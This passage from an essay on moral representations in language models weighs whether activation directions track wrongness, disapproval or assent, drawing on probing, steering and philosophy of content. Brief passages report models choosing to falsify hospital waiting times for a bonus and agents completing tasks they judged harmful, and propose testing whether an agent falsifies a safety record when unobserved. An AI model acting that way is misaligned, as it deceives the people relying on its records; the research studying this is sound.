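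Other base models can judge moral claims more accurately than they do when asked directly. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei asked four base models to label everyday moral claims, such as that it is polite to quit a job without notice, as true or false. Asked directly, Llama-3.1-8B did barely better than chance. For each model, the researchers then searched for a set of labels that did not contradict each other and that the model could easily predict from one another. This method used no human labels and got at least 81% right with all four models. It shows the model many labelled claims at once, which also makes clear what kind of answer to give.

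Tuned models, like base models, can fail to give the right answer even when a probe can read it from their internal states, and this happens on non-moral questions too. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) described fictional worlds in which, for example, smoking prevents lung cancer, and asked eight tuned models what followed. A probe recovered the right answer at least 97% of the time, but the models' yes-or-no answers were right only 35% to 53% of the time.

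The second explanation seems at least as likely as the first. Repeating the experiment with a few answered questions before each story would help to decide between them. Even then, if the base model began to output "Yes" after sympathetic stories, it might only be predicting how the text would continue, since the author of a sympathetic story would probably call the act justified.

### One axis for values and facts

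The tuned model's framing direction also aligned with answer pairs other than "Yes" and "No". Its highest cosine was 0.16 with "True" and "False", 0.09 with "right" and "wrong", and only 0.07 with "justified" and "unjustified", although the question was about justification. This suggests that moral information may feed into a more general state of agreement.

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, argue that models have a state that inclines them towards a judgment. They asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct whether it supported or opposed 175 value statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." It answered "A" for support or "B" for oppose, or gave a rating from 0 to 9. They took the first principal component of the activations for 134 of the statements, chosen so that the model supported about as many as it opposed. At layer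 28 of 48, positions along this component correlated at 0.89 with the model's choices.

Lu and colleagues then derived a second axis from judgments of simple facts, such as whether "a" comes before "b" in the alphabet. Positions along the two axes correlated at 0.995. The values axis also lined up with one for pleasant and unpleasant words, at 0.964. They call it the valence-assent axis because they think it represents both what is good and what the model accepts as true.

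The two axes overlap a good deal, but each also has a large component that the other lacks. When Lu and colleagues compared the axes directly, the similarity was 0.64, and it ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 across eight tuned models. The correlation of 0.995 is compatible with this because different directions can give highly correlated readings. For example, if the activations for a set of statements differ only in their first number, the directions (1, 0) and (0.64, 0.77) give perfectly correlated readings, although their cosine is only 0.64.

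Steering along the axis changed the model's judgments of value statements and of whether news headlines were positive or negative. It also made the model choose "correct" over "incorrect" when offered the two words without a question, but did not affect its choice between "apple" and "banana".

The axis matches the model's answers more closely than it matches the truth. Gemma-2-9B got 51% of the alphabet questions right. Its positions along the axis separated its own "right" and "wrong" answers perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00, but separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.71. In seven of the eight models, the axis predicted the model's own answers better than it predicted the truth. This fits the hypothesis that the axis represents assent, since people assent to falsehoods too, but it also fits the simpler hypothesis that the axis represents the answer the model is about to give.

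### Assent, or a coming "yes"?

In the main task "A" always meant support, so the axis could partly represent that the model is about to answer "A". It cannot represent only that, because it also steered ratings and headline judgments, where the model answered with numbers or with "M" and "N". But the positive end of the axis always corresponded to the affirmative answer, whether that was "support", "positive" or "right". Lu and colleagues never reversed the question so that a model had to answer "no" when it accepted something.

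A tendency to say a certain word is different from assent. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models answering in English lean towards "no" whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated the pull towards a word from the pull towards a verdict in ten recent models, by varying the question, the answer labels and the order of the options across 20 moral dilemmas. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible pull, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a pull of 0.70 towards the word "no" but almost none towards either verdict. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had almost no pull towards either word but one of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, whichever label expressed it. A pull towards the affirmative verdict is closer to assent, but it is too indiscriminate to be a seeming, because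 it favours "I approve" and "I oppose" alike.

The best evidence that models represent something more than the "yes" they are about to output comes from factual questions. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, gave models a proposed answer to a question and asked either whether it was correct or whether it was incorrect. A direction extracted with the first question separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUC of 0.815, but this fell to 0.650 with the second question. Jang and colleagues then found a small set of directions, typically eight, along which activations changed when the instructions changed but the content did not. Removing these from the original direction restored the AUC to 0.802.

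The models represented their assessment of the proposed answer separately from whether it required a "yes" or a "no". When reversing the question made a model contradict itself, this isolated assessment still predicted its original response, with an AUC of 0.95. The reversal disrupted the moral direction only late in the models. Halfway through, the direction worked almost equally well for both questions, but nine-tenths of the way through, the AUCs for the two questions were 0.813 and 0.632.

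Lu and colleagues took their axis from about 60% of the way through Qwen2.5-14B, a model that Jang and colleagues also tested. At that depth, the axis probably represents more than the next word. But Lu and colleagues' task asked for "A" or "B", so part of the axis's effect could still be a push towards one of those letters rather than towards a judgment. When Jang and colleagues steered models with their own direction, the push towards "correct" was 1.30 logits per unit if "A" meant correct, but only 0.46 if "B" did. If the effects of judgment and letter add, the push was 0.88 towards "correct" and 0.42 towards "A".

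### Assent against valence

Even if the axis represents more than an upcoming word, it could represent a favourable view of what a statement describes rather than assent to the statement. The two differ for "torturing the dog was wrong", which people accept even though it describes something bad. Applying Jang and colleagues' reversed questions to moral statements would distinguish between an upcoming word, a favourable view and assent.

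| Statement and question | Coming "Yes" | Assent to the statement | Favourable view of the deed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Torturing the dog was wrong." Is this correct? | High | High | Low |
| "Torturing the dog was wrong." Is this incorrect? | Low | High | Low |
| "Torturing the dog was fine." Is this correct? | Low | Low | Low |
| "Torturing the dog was fine." Is this incorrect? | High | Low | Low |

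The evidence so far is mixed. Lu and colleagues' alphabet statements are neither pleasant nor unpleasant, so valence does not easily explain why the axis separates the ones the model accepts from the rest. But the axis also affected choices between pleasant and unpleasant words when there was no claim to accept. Some of the pleasant words, such as "correct", also express agreement, so results for pairs like "gain" and "loss" alone would be more informative.

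Konrad and colleagues' framing direction does not seem to be just valence. They extracted another direction from pleasant and unpleasant descriptions they wrote of food, music, places and weather. At layer 25, this direction's cosine with the judgment direction was 0.02, compared with 0.31 for the direction from the moral stories. The pleasantness cosine reached 0.14 at a later layer, so pleasantness may influence answers by another route. Shi's verdict direction fits neither hypothesis well, because its effect on permissible acts reversed between rule questions and consequence questions.

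### Reasons that follow the verdict

Lu and colleagues also steered models along the axis while the models wrote out their reasoning. When they pushed Qwen2.5-14B towards accepting that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, it wrote that "i" comes before "h" and concluded that the claim was right. Asked whether toads are frogs, the model emphasised their differences when pushed towards "No" and their shared classification when pushed towards "Yes". They call this the *subordination of reasoning*, meaning that the model builds reasons for a verdict the axis has already fixed.

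Jonathan Haidt, who devised the harmless-taboo stories, has made a similar claim about people. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) summarises his social intuitionist model as the view that quick, automatic, emotional intuitions drive most moral judgment, while reasoning mainly justifies it afterwards. For example, someone disgusted by the story of the family that eats its dead dog might call the act wrong at once and only then suggest that the meat could make the family ill.

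The resemblance is only partial. Haidt's claim is about intuitions that people have naturally, whereas Lu and colleagues imposed the verdict. They also added the axis at every position in the text, so it presumably kept influencing the model as it wrote. The axis may therefore have distorted each step of the argument separately, without the model arguing towards a fixed conclusion. Steering the model only before it starts to reason would distinguish these explanations. Some of the steered models also reasoned correctly and then gave an answer that contradicted their reasoning, so reasoning does not always follow the verdict.

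Reasoning can also correct an unsteered model's first answer. Step-by-step reasoning removed the confusion between morality and grammar in all of Cho and colleagues' models. In *Principled Under Pressure*, two models sometimes chose actions they had separately judged wrong, such as falsifying a hospital's waiting times to win a bonus. When they reasoned about the stakes before choosing, their choices were closer to their judgments than when they first did an equally long task unrelated to morality.

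The comparison with Haidt is even weaker when it comes to emotion. Saim and Jiang added phrases such as "Feeling joy" or "Feeling remorse" to descriptions of contested acts. On average, the positive phrases raised Qwen-3-8B's acceptability ratings by 1.21 points on a seven-point scale and the negative ones lowered them by 1.15, though larger models generally shifted less. People showed no systematic shift. The smaller models may therefore respond to emotional words in a way that human intuition does not.

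### Which is the better candidate?

The moral direction and the assent axis fit different parts of the profile.

| Feature | Moral direction | Assent axis |
|---|---|---|
| Moral content | Some, mixed with wording and pleasantness | None of its own, since it also separates claims about the alphabet |
| Pull towards assent | Present in some tuned models, often spread over several directions | Strong |
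| Independence from considered belief | Partial, as when harm readings survive a decision to comply | Little sign of it, since the axis closely predicts the answer |
| Not being the product of inference | Readable before the model writes any reasoning | Readable before the model writes any reasoning |
| Felt presence | Unknown | Unknown |

A seeming presents a claim as true. This favours the assent axis over a moral direction, which may respond only to what a claim mentions, such as torture. On Bengson's account, the seeming that "a" comes before "b" and the seeming that cruelty is wrong differ only in content, so the assent axis need not be specific to moral claims.

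But the assent axis is so close to the final answer that it looks more like an opinion than a seeming. In the organ case, the consequentialist thinks the doctor should kill, even though the killing still seems wrong. A single axis that follows the opinion can't also represent the seeming. A moral direction could represent it, if it kept inclining the model against the verdict without changing it.

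The best candidate is therefore the moral direction's *effect* on assent. Researchers could measure it by comparing the reading on the assent axis, *a*, with and without the moral direction:

*M* = *a*(model intact) − *a*(moral direction ablated)

Suppose a model instructed to reason as a consequentialist considers the claim that the doctor ought to kill the visitor. Its assent reading is +1, and it agrees. With the moral direction ablated, the reading rises to +3. Then *M* is −2, so the moral direction was lowering the model's assent to a claim it still accepted. Ablating the same direction should not affect its assent to claims about the alphabet.

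This measurement would miss some of the pull if other directions carried the same information, as they seem to in Konrad and colleagues' model, so researchers might have to ablate several at once. None of these experiments has measured *M*. Konrad and colleagues come closest, because they followed information from a story to the point where it pushed the model towards "Yes" or "No", but their directions separate ways of telling a story rather than right acts from wrong ones. If *M* stayed negative after the model had accepted the doctor's killing, the model would have a counterpart of a seeming that persists despite disbelief, as Bealer expects seemings to.

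## What would make a direction represent wrongness and not disapproval?

A slaveholder who thought slavery permissible had a false belief about what is wrong. His belief closely matched what his neighbours approved of, but it was still about wrongness, not their approval. So a state can be about wrongness without being reliable, and it can vary reliably with something it isn't about. For example, the reading on a greenhouse thermometer rises whenever the sun comes out, but it represents the temperature.

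For a moral direction to represent wrongness, a reading at its bad end must be correct if the act is wrong and mistaken if it isn't. Suppose a model trained on the writing of a slaveholding society gives a slave sale a reading at the acceptable end. That reading is accurate if the direction represents the society's disapproval, but mistaken if it represents wrongness. Measuring the reading more carefully wouldn't show which of these the direction represents, because the reading is the same in both cases, so we would need a theory of what makes a state represent one thing rather than another.

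### Criteria for representing anything

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a model's activations represent a property:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the model uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

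Harding treats these as building blocks for a theory, not as necessary and sufficient conditions.

A probe can establish the first. If *H* is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the activations, and *L* is the probe's average error on new examples, both in bits, then

information ≥ *H* − *L*

With equal numbers of wrong and permissible acts, *H* is 1, so an *L* of 0.3 would mean that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about wrongness. But a state that represents only disapproval could do as well. Suppose people disapprove of half the acts, and their disapproval departs from wrongness in 5% of cases, equally often in each direction. A state that encoded disapproval perfectly and nothing else would carry

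1 + 0.05 log₂ 0.05 + 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.71 bits

about wrongness.

Harding would test whether a model uses information about a property by ablating that information from its activations. But she warns that the same activations can carry information about several properties, so removing information about one may disturb information about another. This is almost unavoidable with wrongness and disapproval, because whatever predicts one predicts the other nearly as well. Experiments in which a moral direction affects a model's verdicts therefore don't show which of the two the model is using.

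Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a test for misrepresentation. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. Researchers check whether the model's activations encode the subject as plural. If so, they change the activations to encode it as singular. If the model then writes a singular verb, a misrepresentation probably caused the error.

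The rules of grammar determine which verb is correct, but the moral version of the test has no such standard. Suppose a model condemns a harmless hobby that most people denounce, and researchers make it approve by shifting its reading on the direction towards the good end. They have corrected a mistake if the direction represents wrongness, but introduced one if it represents disapproval. Millière and Buckner accept that the test works only once a theory of content has supplied a standard of correctness.

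*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the third criterion, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves. Rejecting it may be reasonable for grammatical number, where everyone agrees what a mistake would be. It is less helpful for a moral direction, because which readings are mistakes depends on whether the direction represents wrongness or disapproval.

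### Criteria for belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets stricter conditions for a belief-like state, one that marks claims as true or false. The state should be accurate on claims the model can be expected to know, coherent across logically related claims, uniform across subjects, and used by the model. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

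They point out that researchers can test the accuracy condition only on settled claims, which rules out claims such as "humans have free will". On settled claims, "true and believed by most Westerners" may fit the data as well as "true". This problem is worse in ethics, because the moral claims that researchers can treat as settled are mostly the ones nearly everyone accepts. Leaving out controversial claims therefore also leaves out most cases in which wrongness and disapproval differ.

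Coherence is a more promising criterion. A coherent state should treat "that was wrong" and "that was not wrong" as opposites. But in earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein found that the accuracy of probes for truth fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the test included negated sentences. They suspect that a state tracking what most Westerners believe could be coherent enough to meet this criterion.

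However, majority opinion is not always coherent, and researchers could use this to test whether a state tracks it. Suppose a man keeps a lost wallet and lies about it. A third of people think both acts were wrong, a third object only to keeping the wallet, and a third object only to the lie. Then "keeping it was wrong" and "lying was wrong" are each accepted by two-thirds of people, but "both were wrong" is accepted by only one-third. A state that tracked majority opinion would mark the first two claims as true and the third as false. A coherent state that marked the first two as true would also mark the third as true. Coherent marking would be evidence that the state doesn't represent majority opinion, though the state might still represent the opinion of one sensible person.

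### Is a direction only a readout?

One might object that a direction is too simple to be a concept of wrongness. People connect wrongness with harm, blame, excuses and making amends, whereas a direction only places each text on a scale. On this view, the direction is a readout, and the concept lies in how the rest of the network uses that readout.

Some simple algebra shows what this would mean. If a later part of the model multiplies the activations by a grid of weights *W*, moving them along the direction *v* has this effect:

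*W*(*h* + *αv*) = *Wh* + *αWv*

The list *Wv* shows which later features rise or fall with the reading. Two models could give every sentence the same reading but have very different lists. In one model, a reading at the bad end might raise features for guilt and compensation, while in the other it might raise features for gossip and lost reputation. The direction in the first model looks more like a concept of wrongness, and the direction in the second more like one of disapproval. Real models contain steps that this formula leaves out, so researchers would have to trace the effects through several layers.

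The objection is right about where to look for content, but it doesn't follow that the direction represents nothing. The needle of a fuel gauge is only a readout too, and it represents the fuel level because of how it connects to the tank and to the driver's decisions. Harding distinguishes the *vehicle* of a representation, the state that carries the content, from the content itself. A moral direction could be a vehicle whose content depends on what produced it, what it affects, or both. Theories of content disagree about which of these connections matter.

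### What training selected the state to indicate

Fred Dretske based his theory of content on the kind of information that smoke carries about fire. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains, Dretske thought that a state can carry the information that there is a fire only if there is one. Because representations can be false, representing something must involve more than carrying information about it.

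Millière and Buckner illustrate a related problem with a frog whose brain state usually responds to flies but sometimes to bees. If the state represented whatever causes it, it would represent "fly or bee", so it would be accurate even when a bee caused it. Dretske and the *teleosemanticists* reply that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. On this view, the frog's state represents flies if evolution preserved it because it helped frogs catch flies, and in a language model, training takes the place of evolution.

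The first stage of training adjusts a model only according to how well it predicted the text. Suppose the model has processed a description of a theft, and the next words condemn the thief. Once those words are fixed, the adjustment is the same whether or not the theft was wrong. In terms of probability,

*P*(words | writer's attitude, wrongness) = *P*(words | writer's attitude)

so a model that already knew the writer's attitude could not predict the words any better by also knowing whether the act was wrong. On this view, a direction in a base model represents disapproval.

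A realist could reply that if moral facts help to explain what people disapprove of, detecting wrongness would help the model to infer the writer's attitude. Even if that is right, two leading versions of teleosemantics don't clearly imply that the direction represents wrongness. Ruth Millikan looks at what the users of a state need in order to succeed. In a base model, the users are the later layers, and their success depends on the writer disapproving, even if the writer is mistaken. Karen Neander looks at what the mechanism producing the state responds to, which in a model may be only descriptions of injury and deceit.

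Later training might give the direction a different function. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Mollo and Millière that training on human preferences selects internal states for meeting standards that involve the world, such as factual accuracy. The argument is harder to apply to ethics, because people who rate a model's answers can check a claim about the boiling point of water against the world, but can check a claim about wrongness only against their own moral opinions. So this training may make the direction represent the raters' approval instead of the writers'.

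Different training could change what a direction represents. Suppose raters judged an act, learned more of the facts, heard the best objections and then judged it again, and the model was rewarded only for matching the second judgment. If a direction developed under this training and followed the second judgments where the two differed, its function would be to indicate what people condemn on reflection. That is closer to wrongness than first reactions are, although a realist would still distinguish what people condemn on reflection from what is wrong.

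### Causal regulation and Moral Twin Earth

Richard Boyd's theory is more favourable to the view that a direction represents wrongness. In *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), Boyd holds that a word refers to a property if causal processes tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. People once said many false things about gold, but they gradually corrected them through contact with gold. Boyd thinks people have corrected moral talk in a similar way through their experience of human life. He takes goodness to be a natural property, roughly a cluster of things that satisfy human needs and support one another.

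On this theory, if wrongness regulates what people call wrong, and this in turn regulates a model's direction, the direction can represent wrongness even if many of its readings are mistaken. The theory offers little to non-naturalists, who may not think wrongness causes anything.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised the best-known objection to Boyd in the early 1990s. They adapted a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam, which Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, summarise. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps consists of XYZ and not H₂O. Its inhabitants call this liquid "water", but their word refers to XYZ, even if nobody on either planet knows any chemistry. Horgan and Timmons's moral version goes as follows:

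1. Suppose that on Earth a consequentialist property, such as failing to bring about the best outcome, regulates the use of "wrong".
2. The inhabitants of Moral Twin Earth use their word "wrong" for the same purposes, to criticise acts and to decide what to do. But they feel guilt more readily and sympathy less, and a different property, such as breaching certain duties, regulates their use of it.
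3. If Boyd is right, the two words refer to different properties, just as the two words "water" do.
4. An Earthling who says it isn't wrong for the doctor to kill the visitor for his organs, and a Twin Earthling who says it is, could then both be right. They would be talking past each other.
5. But they seem to disagree. Two people arguing about water would stop once they learned that one meant H₂O and the other XYZ. The Earthling and the Twin Earthling could learn everything about what regulates their words and still have something to argue about.
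6. So causal regulation does not determine what "wrong" refers to.

A defender of Boyd can deny the fifth step and say that the two groups merely have conflicting plans, which they mistake for a disagreement about one property. But most people find it hard not to see the two groups as disagreeing.

The objection has less force against a model that only predicts text. Suppose one model is trained on Earth's writing and another on Twin Earth's, and they give opposite readings of the doctor's act. If each reading only helps to predict what local writers would say, the models don't disagree, because their readings are about different writers. If both models advise the same hospital on whether to take the organs, they do seem to disagree, because the hospital can't follow both. This apparent disagreement seems to come from the role the readings play in deciding what to do.

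Evidence about how readings change over time could alter Boyd's verdict. Researchers could train models on text from successive decades and compare their readings for, say, boiling lobsters alive. If the readings moved further toward "wrong" as evidence accumulated that lobsters feel pain, facts about the act would be helping to regulate the direction. If they changed only with fashion, disapproval would be the better candidate for what the direction represents. A finished model's weights no longer change, so this kind of correction happens only from one model to the next.

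### Guiding choice

In *Conceptual Role Semantics for Moral Terms* (2001), Ralph Wedgwood argues that a moral term gets its meaning from its role in practical reasoning. On his account, judging that one act is a better thing to do than another commits a person to preferring the first, and the judgment refers to whatever relation between the acts makes this rule of reasoning correct. Earthlings and Twin Earthlings follow the same rule, so their words refer to the same relation and they really disagree. A non-naturalist can accept this theory, because it fixes reference without requiring that wrongness cause anyone's judgment.

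A direction in a base model probably fails Wedgwood's condition, since the model decides only which words come next. An instruction-tuned model working as an agent is a better candidate. The models that La Cava and Tagarelli steered made different choices, but they were choosing as a fictional character, so the direction may only have changed their prediction of what that character would do. The computer-using agents that judged tasks harmful and completed them anyway don't show that the condition fails, because it concerns what a judgment commits someone to, and people also do things they judge wrong. A direction that never affected an agent's choices would be a clearer failure.

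Expected disapproval can also guide choice, at least in someone who wants to be liked. Researchers could separate the two by testing cases where nobody would disapprove. Suppose an agent can falsify a safety record to finish its task, and the prompt makes clear that nobody will find out, or that everyone involved would be pleased. If ablating the direction still makes falsification more likely, the direction was restraining the agent even though disapproval was unlikely. If ablation has this effect only when someone might disapprove, the direction works more like a concern for approval.

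A moral concept's role also includes connecting principles to cases. Someone who thinks loyalty matters a great deal should usually take a betrayal more seriously than someone who doesn't. MINT's *Language Model Moral Competence* summarises a study in which Nunes and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 one questionnaire about abstract moral values and another about concrete cases. The answers to the first explained between 1% and 10% of the variation in the second, compared with 17% to 38% for people. These models are now old, and repeating the comparison with current ones would show whether the connection is still so weak.

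Millière and Buckner mention a deeper doubt about whether the statistical connections a model learns from text are the inferential connections that give a concept its meaning, or only simulate them without committing the model to anything. If only a subject with commitments can meet Wedgwood's condition, no experiment on a direction alone could show that a model meets it.

### Is wrongness easier to refer to?

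People's use of a word usually fits several properties about equally well. David Lewis proposed that some properties are more *eligible* to be meant than others, because they mark real divisions in the world. "Green" means green, not "green if examined before the year 3000 and otherwise blue", although both fit everything anyone has said so far. Philosophers call this idea reference magnetism. Mark van Roojen, and later Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson, used it to answer the Moral Twin Earth argument. If wrongness is highly eligible, people on both planets can refer to it although neither group uses the word perfectly.

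One can think of an interpretation's score as

score = fit with use − complexity of the property

Suppose disapproval fits 95 of a direction's 100 readings and wrongness fits 85. Wrongness is still the better interpretation if it is simpler by more than 10 points. Nobody has a scale that measures complexity in such points, but the example shows how a direction could represent wrongness even though its readings match disapproval more often.

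Whether eligibility favors wrongness over disapproval depends on what wrongness is. For Lewis, a property is more eligible the more simply it can be defined in terms of the fundamental ones. A non-naturalist who counts wrongness as fundamental can therefore call it extremely eligible. If wrongness is instead a complicated matter of human welfare and social rules, it has no such advantage. "What the writers of this training text condemned" is also a complicated property, but disapproval in general is a familiar human attitude and may be quite eligible. Suffering may be quite eligible too, and it would be a strong competitor if the direction mostly responded to pain.

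Experiments can measure only the fit. If most of a direction's departures from wrongness had no common cause, it would be easy to dismiss them as errors. If nearly all of them followed what people condemn, that would support disapproval, but the greater eligibility of wrongness might still outweigh this evidence. The slaveholder's mistakes also followed his society's opinion, and he was still thinking about wrongness.

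### Inheriting the reference of "wrong"

Perhaps a model can get its moral content from people rather than establishing it independently. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a word's history can be enough to make it refer to something. They imagine a student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim, it is false but still about Peano, because Luke has joined a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Similarly, most people can't tell an elm from a beech, but they still refer to elms when they say "elm" because they defer to people who can tell the difference.

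A language model's training text has the same kind of history, so the model's words may refer too if it belongs to the community that uses them. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether it does. But speakers may also need to intend to use a word as others do. Putnam set a condition of this kind, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) warns against making it trivial. The paper also describes two ways around the condition. Koch argues that a model's design takes the place of the intention, since it makes the model continue existing patterns of use. Pepp argues that mechanical repetition is enough.

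Mandelkern and Linzen's examples are names and natural kinds, and their argument is harder to extend to "wrong" for two reasons. First, chemists can say what makes a liquid the same as water, but there is no group that everyone accepts as experts on wrongness. A model could still inherit the word's ordinary English meaning without deferring to experts. Second, some philosophers think moral words express attitudes and don't refer to a property. If they are right, the meaning a model inherits would also express an attitude.

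The second difficulty is that what a model's word refers to may differ from what its direction represents. Someone who can't tell elms from beeches still refers only to elms when she uses the word "elm", though she may have nothing in her head that represents elms as distinct from beeches. Similarly, a model's word "wrong" could refer to wrongness while its moral direction represents only what people tend to condemn. Deference therefore supports the claim that the model's word refers to wrongness, but more is needed to show that the direction represents it.

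There would be more reason to think the direction refers to what the word "wrong" refers to if it affected the model's use of "wrong" more than its use of "frowned upon". Researchers could test this by steering the model along the direction while it completes sentences such as "Everyone frowned upon the marriage, but it was …". If the direction is tied to the word "wrong", steering should change the completion but have much less effect on whether the model reports that people frowned.

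Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, would question the contrast between wrongness and disapproval. They regard morality as a *social object*, which a society builds from the many ways its members use and experience moral ideas. On their view, even a model without any training in good behaviour grasps morality in concept, because the text it was trained on contains those ideas. They discuss a hypothetical model whose answer is that there is nothing wrong with helping a friend spread fake news. They suggest that one might treat this answer as evidence of a moral outlook that exists in society before correcting the model.

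This comes close to saying that a direction represents wrongness by representing social attitudes. That view fits how models learn, and it allows for conflict, since Pock and colleagues describe society's moral ideas as perpetually at odds. But it makes moral reform hard to describe. An abolitionist in a slaveholding society who said that slavery was wrong meant that people who approved of it were mistaken. She was not reporting one of the society's conflicting attitudes.

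### Moral performance and moral competence

In their 2026 *Nature* roadmap for evaluating moral competence, Haas, Bridgers and Manzini draw a related distinction between *moral performance*, a model's ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, and *moral competence*, its ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Kant's shopkeeper shows moral performance without moral competence. He gives every customer the correct change, but only because a reputation for honesty is good for business, and he would stop if cheating became profitable.

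The shopkeeper has moral competence as Kilov and colleagues define it, which is the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, but he lacks it in the sense that Haas and colleagues use. The difference matters in practice because competence should carry over to new situations. According to UAB, one co-author's university, Haas and colleagues regard competence as probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale.

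Haas and colleagues describe three obstacles to measuring moral competence. A model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it (the *facsimile problem*). Moral decisions depend on many considerations, including non-moral ones, and which of them matter varies with context. And a model's users around the world hold more than one reasonable moral outlook. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar also argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations may not adequately test moral reasoning.

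Moral directions could help with the facsimile problem because they let researchers examine how a model produces its answer. Suppose a model advises against reading someone's diary. Researchers could add that the owner gave permission, which is morally relevant, and separately change the colour of the cover, which is not. In a competent model, the permission should change the activation along the direction, and that change should in turn alter the advice, while the colour should affect neither. If the advice changed but the activation did not, the model would be reaching its answer in some other way.

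Competence still would not establish that the direction represents wrongness. Permission to read someone's diary makes reading it less wrong, but it also makes people less likely to disapprove. Competence also does not require representing wrongness. A person may help a stranger because the stranger is in pain, without thinking that it would be wrong to walk past. A model could respond in the same way to pain, deceit and consent, and so act for morally relevant reasons, without any state that represents wrongness itself.

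## Can a representation learned from human text track moral truth?

Even if a moral direction represents wrongness, its readings might usually be false, as a slaveholder's beliefs about slavery were. To track moral truth, the readings would have to vary with which acts are wrong, and not by accident. A language model learns about cruelty from what people wrote about it, so any connection between its readings and moral truth has to depend on human attitudes and descriptions.

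### A chain with two links

On the simplest picture, people's approval matches the moral truth to some degree, and a model's activations match people's approval to some degree. Let *a* be the share of acts that approval gets right, and *m* the share on which a probe's reading agrees with approval. If the two kinds of error are independent, the share that the probe gets right is

*p* = *am* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *m*)

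The second term counts acts on which the probe disagrees with a mistaken verdict and so lands on the correct one. Suppose approval is right on 80% of acts and the probe agrees with approval on 95%. For 1,000 acts, the numbers are:

| | Probe agrees with approval | Probe disagrees with approval |
|---|---|---|
| Approval is right (800 acts) | 760 correct | 40 mistaken |
| Approval is mistaken (200 acts) | 190 mistaken | 10 correct |

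The probe is right on 77% of all the acts, but on only 5% of those where approval is mistaken. On a test with labels based on approval, it would score 95%, and the 190 mistakes it shares with the people who supplied the labels would count as correct. A probe that tracked wrongness perfectly would score only 80% on the same test, so researchers who kept the probe with the best score, as they usually do, would discard the perfect probe.

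This result depends heavily on the assumption that the errors are independent. If all 50 of the probe's disagreements with approval fell on acts that approval gets wrong, the probe would be right on 85% of acts and would correct a quarter of approval's mistakes. If they all fell on acts that approval gets right, the probe would be right on 75%. A model can therefore do better than its sources only if it disagrees with them mostly where they are wrong, and something other than their approval has to guide the disagreement.

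### Do the errors cancel?

In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics*, Lazar asks why models learn good moral reasoning from text that also contains so much bad reasoning. One possible answer is that aggregation largely cancels writers' mistakes if those mistakes differ, because a pattern common to most writers shapes a model's weights more than one writer's quirks do.

The Marquis de Condorcet published the relevant mathematics in 1785. If *n* judges decide independently, and each is right with probability *q*, a majority is right with probability

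*P* = the sum, over every *k* greater than *n*/2, of C(*n*, *k*) *q*ᵏ (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges from *n*. With 101 judges who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. With 101 judges who are each right 40% of the time, it is right about 2% of the time. Aggregation strengthens whatever tendency the judges already have.

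Now suppose the judges share a blind spot. Each is right 70% of the time on four-fifths of questions, but only 20% of the time on the remaining fifth, where the same upbringing misleads them all. A single judge is still right 60% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6). But the majority is almost always right on the first four-fifths and almost always wrong on the rest, so its accuracy is about 80%, and adding more judges would not raise it.

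Many of the worst moral errors had causes shared by the people who made them. Slaveholders, for example, had the same financial interest in slavery and heard similar sermons about it. Laws in much of the American South also kept enslaved people from learning to write, so those most likely to judge slavery wrong left the fewest texts.

Some evidence suggests that models end up closer to a group's view than most of its members are. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) compared three models, including Claude Sonnet 4, with nearly 700 people who had marked the moral values in more than 100,000 texts from news sites, forums and social networks. The models typically ranked among the best 25% of the annotators. They modelled the disagreement among annotators instead of simply treating the majority's answer as correct. But the standard still came from the annotators' own answers,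 so a blind spot they all had would not have lowered anyone's rank. The task was also to recognise moral values in a text, not to say whether an act was right.

### Eliciting judgments without human labels

If human labels contain human errors, one remedy is to do without them. The method that Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei used to get moral judgments from base models is called Internal Coherence Maximization, and it comes from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. It gives each possible set of labels a score

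*U* = *αP* − *I*

where *P* is the sum of the log probabilities that the model gives to each label after seeing all the others, *I* counts contradictions, such as ranking A above B and also B above A, and *α* sets the balance between them. Without *I*, the method could score well by giving every example the same label.

The search starts from a few random labels, typically eight. It then repeatedly picks an example, assigns it the label that is most likely under the model given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally if the score falls, to avoid getting stuck with a poor set of labels.

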